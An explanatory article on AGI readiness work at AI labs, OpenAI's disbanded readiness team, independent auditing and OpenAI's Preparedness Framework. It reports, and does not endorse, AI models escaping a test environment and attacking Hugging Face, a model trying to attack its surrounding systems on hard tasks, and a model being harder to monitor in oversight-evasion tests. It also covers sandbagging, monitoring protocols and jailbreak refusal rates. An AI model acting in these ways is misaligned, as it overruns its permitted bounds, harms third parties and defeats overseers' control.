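# AGI readiness work at AI labs and how it differs from safety evaluation

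## What AGI readiness and safety evaluation mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are among the companies trying to build it. Some of their staff work on AGI readiness, which means preparing the company and the rest of society for AGI through economic research, institutional planning, philosophy and public debate. Other staff do safety evaluation. They test a particular model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and check whether the safeguards around it work.

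Network security shows the difference. To find out whether a new model can help an attacker break into a network, evaluators have it attack well-defended systems, see how far it gets, and compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the lab decided in advance that it must act. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

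That dealt with what OpenAI would do about Astra, but a hospital has other things to decide. It has to determine which machines to patch first when flaws turn up faster than its staff can fix them, who has the authority to cut off the network, and how the wards will run on paper in the meantime. A power company has similar decisions to make. The answers hardly depend on whether the attacker uses Astra or a rival's model six months later, and no test of Astra would supply them. Somebody has to work with the hospitals and power companies to write the plan, which is part of readiness work.

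### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In September 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Its launch essay instead describes AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

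The charter defines AGI by performance at paid work, so a system could qualify while being very bad at tasks nobody pays for. Because the charter requires a system to be better than people at only "most" of this work, people could still be better at a good deal of it. The Institute's definition uses "all", which rules this out. The charter is stricter in another respect, since it requires a system to work autonomously and outperform people, whereas a system could meet the Institute's definition by matching them.

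There are many other definitions of AGI. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the term commonly means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also cites a 1997 definition by a writer on international security, who described systems that rival the brain "in complexity and speed". *Position* (2023), a DeepMind survey of such definitions, argues that AGI need not work like the brain, because the neural networks behind today's language models succeeded without learning the way people do. *A Definition of AGI*, by a large group of mostly academic researchers, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and divides that into testable parts using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human mental abilities.

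### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

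Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, told the Financial Times later that month that it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved. A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), reports that he thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's definition. Legg also kept to his earlier forecast of a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

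It is hard to say whether Brockman or Huang was right, because neither said what would count as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, Brockman agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI sounded unsettled. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either man's statement, and no generally accepted test to judge them by. It did collect impressive evidence on Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the model must work out for itself, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the testers' standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers caution that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also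 disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem in mathematics. A stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The disagreement was therefore partly about which system to judge.

Huang's case was the weaker one. Roytburg points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that Huang had already declared AGI twice, and that in March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a benchmark missing from his September post. Huang also has a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells AI chips. The AI critic Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this complaint but also criticizes Marcus, arguing that several tasks in his own ten-task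 test of AGI look more like superintelligence. Forrester has a point, since one of the tasks is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which most well-educated adults could not do.

The definition of AGI matters little to a safety evaluator. Astra crossed OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold whether or not anyone calls it AGI, because the threshold concerns one ability. The definition matters more in readiness work because it shapes what people prepare for. Someone who starts from OpenAI's charter will think mostly about wages, taxes, and what people live on once software does most paid tasks better than they do. A definition based on the full range of human cognition also gives people reason to think about schooling and the purpose of a human life. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the DeepMind Institute's opening essays cover a similarly wide range,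 from economic policy to human flourishing.

The definition of AGI also affects the deadline for readiness work. If Brockman is right, any plan that was supposed to be in place before AGI is already late. Under Legg's forecast, there is an even chance that planners will still have time in 2028.

### Readiness of the company and of the world

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he left the company in October 2024. He took being ready for AGI to mean, roughly, being able to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" in a safe, secure and beneficial way. Labs develop and deploy AI systems, while legislatures, regulators and courts do much of the governing. Fortune (2024) similarly described the team's task as thinking about policies to help both the company and society prepare.

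A lab and the world outside it can differ in how ready they are for AGI. A lab might guard its models well, think hard before using them internally, and employ people who speak up when something looks wrong, yet release its product in a country whose government has no one who can assess it. Or a well-staffed and alert government might find that the lab is cutting corners. When Brundage left OpenAI, he said that neither it nor any other leading lab was ready, and that the world was not ready either. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question.

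A lab also has very different powers over the two. It can order changes to its own security or release process, but it can only contribute research, money, early access or advice to everyone else's readiness, and it depends on others to act on them.

### Neighbouring kinds of work

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for testing models, belongs to safety evaluation, although its name suggests readiness work. The general term for such a document is a frontier safety framework. It contains a lab's published rules on which test results require which safeguards or prevent a release.

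Alignment research is different again. It is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Astra's release involved some of each. An OpenAI research executive, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended, which is alignment work. Evaluators then found that Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI wanted in tests of whether it could evade oversight, a decline that Axios reports the company called serious. What a bank or a regulator should do about AI agents whose reasoning has become harder to follow is a readiness question, and neither the training nor the test answers it. OpenAI draws a similar line in its statement of principles from 2026, where it foresees periods in which the world must solve "serious alignment, safety, or societal problems" before the company goes further.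 (heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reads those principles as a shift away from AGI and towards present-day questions of power, so the company's own emphasis may be moving.)

AGI readiness research is harder to distinguish from policy advocacy, which is a company's effort to win support for positions it has already taken. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the work could have come out against the company's interests, and whether the company would then have let its staff publish it, but outsiders can rarely check. The DeepMind Institute describes its essays as conversation starters that "should not be read as Google's official view". Yet one essay on its site is a proposal by Demis Hassabis for how to test frontier models. He chairs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the tests would affect, so readers may fairly question how unofficial the proposal is.

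The "AI readiness" indices that rank countries or firms are easier to set aside because they measure how well placed each is to adopt AI, scoring things like skills, data and computing infrastructure. A hospital group that put AI agents into every department would do well on such an index, but it might still have no plan for an attacker using a model against its network. It would also have more to lose in an attack because more of its work would run through software.

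### Whether AGI is too vague to plan for

Some critics think the whole enterprise rests on a bad concept. In *The Myth of AGI* (June 2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the term has no precise meaning and refers to no particular technology that is about to arrive. They say its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people who offer them. Their best example is a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, a criterion that is measurable but of no use to a hospital.

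Hanna and Bender also argue that belief in AGI lends credibility to promises that software will fix homelessness, disease or the climate, which lets officials and executives put off dealing with those problems by other means. The belief also draws money and attention towards both building AGI and protecting against it. On this view, readiness work is part of the problem, because a lab that prepares the public for AGI is also telling the public that AGI is coming and that the lab is the one bringing it. Hanna and Bender see the belief's influence in policy too, citing the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed.

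Part of Hanna and Bender's argument has aged badly. They describe chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, and treat autonomous science as a promise such programs cannot support. A program proficient only at that is very unlikely to have worked out the goals of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments, or to have helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, as Axios reports Astra did. Hanna and Bender's complaint about vagueness has held up much better. Fifteen months after they wrote, the head of the main chip supplier announced AGI without defining it, and specialists looking for a test to settle the matter found none that everybody accepted.

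But people can prepare for AGI even if the term is vague, by tying their preparation to particular effects. The hospital's plan depends on what attackers can do to its network. An economist designing insurance against lost wages needs an estimate of how many jobs will go and how quickly, but doesn't need to decide whether the software responsible is generally intelligent. Brundage's definition is close to this approach, since it refers to "increasingly capable" systems and sets no endpoint. *Economic policy for AGI*, a DeepMind Institute essay by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, similarly evaluates eleven policies for the disruption that more advanced and more widespread AI might cause. A government could adopt any of them without siding with Huang or Legg.

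This seems right but incomplete. Most of the practical work still makes sense on this view, but it requires a guess about how large the effects will be, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over that guess. In a survey that Roytburg reports and the economist Basil Halperin helped to run, most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talk of growth of 5 or 10 per cent or more. Halperin suggests gauging expectations by the real interest rate, which should rise by about one point for each extra point of expected growth. It barely moved when Astra was released, so investors, at least, were not betting on the larger figure. A retraining budget might be a sensible response to an extra half a point of growth, but growth of 10 per cent, with software doing most of the work, would raise the question of how people are to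 get an income at all.

The reply also leaves the charge about interests unanswered. Naming an effect makes a plan easier to check, but a lab that pays for the research still chooses which effects its staff study, and a company that sells automation to employers has an obvious reason to favor some questions about job loss over others.

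## OpenAI's AGI Readiness team

OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when Brundage resigned in October 2024. He had joined OpenAI's Policy team as a research scientist more than six years earlier, and later became Head of Policy Research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, a post he published in his last week, is the fullest account of the team. Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, two colleagues who left soon afterwards, have described some of what it leaves out.

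### What the team did

Brundage's job was to advise OpenAI's executives and board. He wrote that he had already told them "a fair amount" about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were. He did not publish that advice, so outsiders cannot tell what the gaps were or whether OpenAI closed them.

Until shortly before it was disbanded, the team included an economic research group under Pamela Mishkin. It was also working on "levels of AI", a framework that divides progress into stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* credits the team with devising OpenAI's five stages of AI progress, but Brundage said only that the team had been "fleshing out" the framework. He thought the term AGI encouraged people to think of it as something a system either has or doesn't. With a series of levels, a company can ask what it needs to have in place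 before it reaches each one.

Some of the work directly affected how OpenAI released its models. Brundage credits the two teams he led, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, with starting the company's external red teaming programme, in which outside experts look for a model's most harmful capabilities and weakest defences. He also credits them with driving the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. He doesn't say which team did what, but Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that his remit shrank over the years, from safety testing methods and present-day governance to how to handle a possible superhuman AGI. Most of the red teaming and system card work therefore probably came from Policy Research.

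Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, which other companies use to build on its models, and later moved to Brundage's part of the company. Her farewell message listed the "frontier policy issues" she had worked on there: dangerous capability evaluations, digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences that matter morally) and the governance of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. She called this a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" and was glad that OpenAI had supported it.

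She described the team again in May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that the team's task was to think about the risks of AGI and how to mitigate them, and that the team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability. OpenAI was an obvious candidate to be one of those companies, so it was paying people to study a danger that its own success could create. This is some evidence that the team did more than policy advocacy.

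Her testimony needs some care because Musk's lawyers called her to support their case that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The newspaper also reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close its Superalignment team, which looked for technical ways to control AI much smarter than people, but OpenAI had closed that team in May of that year. The mistake could be hers or the reporter's, and it doesn't affect her description of her own team, which fits what Brundage wrote.

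### The overlap with safety evaluation

Campbell listed dangerous capability evaluations as a policy issue, alongside sentience and agents. These evaluations are a central part of safety evaluation, but they also require policy decisions about which capabilities are worth testing for, what a company should do about a bad result, and whether to tell a government about it.

Adler's career more clearly spanned both safety evaluation and AGI readiness. The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview with him, divides his four years at the company into product safety, dangerous capability evaluations, ways of proving that someone online is a real person, and finally AGI readiness. MATS's *Steven Adler*, his biography at the research training programme, adds that his evaluation team also tested whether AI systems could do useful AI research, a skill they would need for recursive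 self-improvement. Having built those tests, he was well placed to advise on what a company should do if a model passed them.

The two fields therefore shared people and subject matter, but different teams at OpenAI handled them. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* describes a separate Preparedness team that was responsible for tracking and evaluating catastrophic risks from the company's models.

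### Not ready, but perhaps on track

Brundage concluded that neither the labs nor the world were ready for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's own leaders to disagree. They could accept that conclusion because what matters is whether the labs and the world will be ready by the time AGI arrives.

Whether the company and the world were on track was, he wrote, "a complex function" of several things:

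- how the culture of safety and security develops, where he thought recent additions to OpenAI's board were a step in the right direction
- how regulation changes the incentives of the organisations building AI
- what turns out to be true about the capabilities of AI and the difficulty of making it safe
- various other factors, which he didn't name

A lab controls much of the first item and can lobby over the second, but it can only discover the third. It is therefore hard to tell whether a lab is on track. Brundage gave no date or probability, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

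Campbell was less reassured by changes to the board. She testified that the directors who joined after the board fired and rehired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. She and Brundage may have had different directors in mind, because he was writing almost a year later.

He gave examples of how the world was unready, which makes that claim easier to assess than his claim about OpenAI. One was that the part of the US government that oversees exports of advanced chips was badly short of staff and money. He also found existing proposals for handling international competition over AI either bad or too vague to judge. He expected that within years AI could, given the right policies, let most people retire early at a high standard of living, and he saw no political or cultural preparation for that. He was more guarded about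 OpenAI. In his message to colleagues, reproduced in The Obsolete Newsletter, he wrote that they had "only so much time" to improve the company's culture and processes. He singled out decisions about internal deployment, or using a model inside the company, as increasingly important.

Brundage used to argue that forecasting when AI would reach a given ability was not the best use of people's time, since many of the right policies hardly depended on the date. By 2024 he had changed his mind. He now thought most policymakers would not act unless they believed the matter was urgent, and that somebody had to show them credibly that it was.

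### Why he left

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and said he found it hard to rank them. One was that he could not publish on every subject he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles. He thought some limits in industry were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but he said the constraints had "become too much" for him.

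Another was bias. He thought it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and he said that others were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Readiness researchers at any lab can face similar distrust. They may see what is coming first, but when they warn that governments should hurry, people often dismiss it as hype.

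He also felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had advised OpenAI's leaders on the company's readiness, and he expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside.

Some observers suspected a less friendly reason for Brundage's departure. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes an X user who reasoned that Brundage would surely have more to say in future, so if he was finished advising the executives, they must not have been listening. Meyer suggests instead that losing the economists to a new boss may have been the "final straw", after OpenAI had hired senior political figures who took over some of Brundage's earlier policy work. Both explanations are guesses that Brundage's own post doesn't support, and he told readers that most of them should take a job at OpenAI if they could.

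But his politeness doesn't settle the matter. Altman was among the people he thanked for comments on drafts of the post. The Obsolete Newsletter also points out that a departing critic who still hopes the company will improve has a reason to hold back, because harsh words could scare off the safety-minded recruits it needs. There had been friction over publishing before. Meyer recalls that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

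### Where the people and projects went

OpenAI moved Mishkin's economists under Ronnie Chatterji, its new chief economist, and spread the remaining staff among other teams. Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to hand some projects to the Mission Alignment team Achiam was building. OpenAI gave no reasons for the dissolution, according to heise online's *OpenAI dissolves AGI consulting team*. A company spokesperson praised Brundage's plan to do independent research and said OpenAI was excited to follow the impact of that work.

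Campbell could have looked for another job at OpenAI, but she saw nowhere there to continue the same kind of work, and left at the end of 2024. Adler left around the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that he later called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment.

### A safety team or a policy team?

Press reports differed on whether the team OpenAI had closed worked on safety or policy, and some were internally inconsistent. NBC DFW, which carried a CNBC story, used "another safety team" in its headline but wrote in the text that the team "advised the company". Rafieyan's *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI* calls Brundage a senior policy adviser in its first sentence. Meyer's headline refers to a "safety expert", while his article describes a team that thought about policies. The Decoder made the strongest safety claim, writing that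 the team was responsible for "developing safeguards" around advanced AI.

Other outlets stayed closer to Brundage's description. Quartz said the team advised OpenAI on how ready the world was, and McKay called him a policy leader in *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*.

"Policy team" is the better label, though it leaves out some of the team's history. Brundage advised and published, and neither he nor Campbell described the team as building safeguards or running the tests that OpenAI required before a release. Closing the team did not directly weaken the protections on OpenAI's next model, though a reader of The Decoder could reasonably conclude that it had. OpenAI lost a group whose job was to tell its leaders what they were unprepared for, and to study questions that no product team needed answered.

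The safety label was still understandable. The news came five months after the end of Superalignment, whose co-leader Jan Leike had said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Brundage's teams had also started some of OpenAI's safety practices. Both closures fit a pattern of OpenAI disbanding groups that worked on long-term issues, although Superalignment did technical research and AGI Readiness mostly did policy.

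### Advice without a veto

A team like this can still start practices that others carry on, such as external red teaming, and tell a board things that executives would rather not raise. Brundage thought culture mattered especially at AI companies because regulation settled so few of their decisions. In his farewell message, he told colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up even when it was hard, and that people overestimate the downsides of raising concerns.

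The team's advice mattered only if somebody acted on it. Meyer reports that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. An adviser could have told the board that this was too little time, but could not have extended the testing. The team also could not prevent its own dissolution.

The lack of a veto matters less for the half of readiness work that deals with how prepared the world outside the company is. An economist studying lost wages can work without the power to stop a release, but she needs data, time and permission to publish her findings, so limits on publishing hinder her more. A lab that wants useful work from such a team could loosen its publication review without changing its release process.

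### AVERI and independent auditing

In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank, to work on outside checks on AI labs. It launched publicly in January 2026. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he said that labs "write their own rules" and that nobody forces them to work with outside experts.

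AVERI wants auditors to have secure access to non-public information so they can verify labs' claims about safety and security and assess the labs' systems and practices against agreed standards. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that outside auditors usually get only the public API access available to any paying customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Adler co-wrote, sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 resembles the limited outside testing that labs already buy, and Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

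The paper also argues for auditing the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. Such an audit could have examined the nine days allowed for GPT-4o, which a test of the finished model would miss. It would also cover the internal deployment decisions that Brundage warned his colleagues about when he left.

AVERI has no power over releases either. Brundage hopes others will make audits hard to refuse. Kahn reports that Brundage expects pressure from business customers, insurers and investors, and possibly from regulation or international agreements. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also raises the idea of an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees financial auditors, with the power to impose fines or withdraw accreditation.

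Staying independent of the labs is still difficult. When Brundage left OpenAI, he hesitated over its offer of funding, computing credits and early access to models, even though OpenAI would not review his publications. By AVERI's launch, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two other companies had offered it credits for using their models. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, and its donors included non-executive lab employees and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that writes standards for auditors to check. No single donor supplied most of the money. AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not plan to become a commercial auditor, so it has less to gain from pleasing the labs than a firm that depends on their fees.

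By September 2026 independent auditing had powerful supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in development, with about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no agreement on what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators who work and socialise with a company's staff will befriend them and find it hard to criticise them.

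Chiodo objects even more strongly to Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact sensitive or proprietary material. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but the legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". Under these terms, evaluators would not face OpenAI-style review of their opinions, but Anthropic would still decide which of their evidence the public could see.

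## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing. The framework covers testing models and preparing safeguards for them, while preparing society was part of the AGI Readiness team's job.

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025, and the company was still using its thresholds when it released Astra in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds.

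### Choosing what to track

The framework deals only with severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm
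- severe: the harm would be on the scale just described
- net new: nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right

The three capabilities that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", which could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. These include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), undermining safeguards, and acting for long periods without human direction. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also on the list, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without classified information.

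The second criterion is reasonable for a framework that relies on tests, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But even a severe risk can stay off the main list because it is hard to measure.

### The High and Critical thresholds

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

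| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
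| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer | Does research at a superhuman level, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must protect it with strong security while developing it. If that capability is in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model with High cyber capability might be able to break out of OpenAI's own controls, so the company also needs safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before using it on a large scale internally.

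At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Version 2 doesn't specify these safeguards, but it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified some that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about version 2, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI more or less agreed, writing that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

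The framework also includes a little readiness work. OpenAI commits to contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence if a model has High cyber capability, and to pandemic preparedness if one has Critical biological capability. But the framework has no test of whether OpenAI has contributed enough, so these commitments are much looser than the framework's other commitments.

### From test to decision

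The procedure applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance. Finally, it applies to big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), which would let anyone run and modify the model.

Testing starts with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could by using its highest settings, the best supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

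Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red teaming or a laboratory study by an outside organisation. The group also considers how good the tests were, so the scores don't automatically determine its decision.

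Staff also write a Safeguards Report for a model over the threshold. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. A malicious user and a misaligned model (one that does harm without being directed to) need separate treatment because refusals and identity checks, for example, may stop a criminal but do nothing about an agent that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards.

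OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He also appoints the group's members and chair. The framework explicitly allows him to decide without consulting the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The Safety Advisory Group therefore has no veto, and neither did the AGI Readiness team. Its position is still stronger in one way, because the rules require OpenAI to send it a report on every covered model before release and to document the company's reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. No comparable procedure required anyone to ask for the AGI Readiness team's advice.

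OpenAI may also relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

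### Persuasion

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion. A model would have reached Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in version 2 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports state laws on tracing where AI-generated content comes from.

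The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that much of the response to AI persuasion has to come from society, but he did not think this excused OpenAI, given how extreme the old Critical threshold was. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, and its answer was to bring persuasion back at least as a research category.

OpenAI has a point about ordinary persuasion, because it is hard to see what test score should stop a release. Suppose a model is slightly better than a human campaigner at changing people's minds. Its effect on an election would depend on how many people used it, whether they knew they were talking to a machine, what the other side was using, and how much voters trusted the press. A laboratory test of the model can't measure any of these factors, and the damage would build up over months of conversations that each looked harmless.

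This argument doesn't work for a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, which would be dangerous under nearly any social conditions. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether. The research categories exist for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria for tracking, and OpenAI moved nuclear weapons into them in the same revision. So thezvi's more modest suggestion seems right.

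OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The document covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it counts much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

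### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November. OpenAI began to plan as though every new model might reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High.

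In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that testing a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous, and that a framework focused on release could miss risks that arise earlier. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks.

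On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. It had not yet established that Astra was over the threshold, but it acted anyway, which is sensible because evaluations give only a lower bound on capability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training. It also said that it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

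OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that before the Hugging Face incident the company had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covered. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

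On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts also set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. This result is the most convincing because it comes closest to what the threshold describes.

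The evidence on safeguards was more mixed. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one attempt in twelve to OpenAI's other defences, such as automated filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did.

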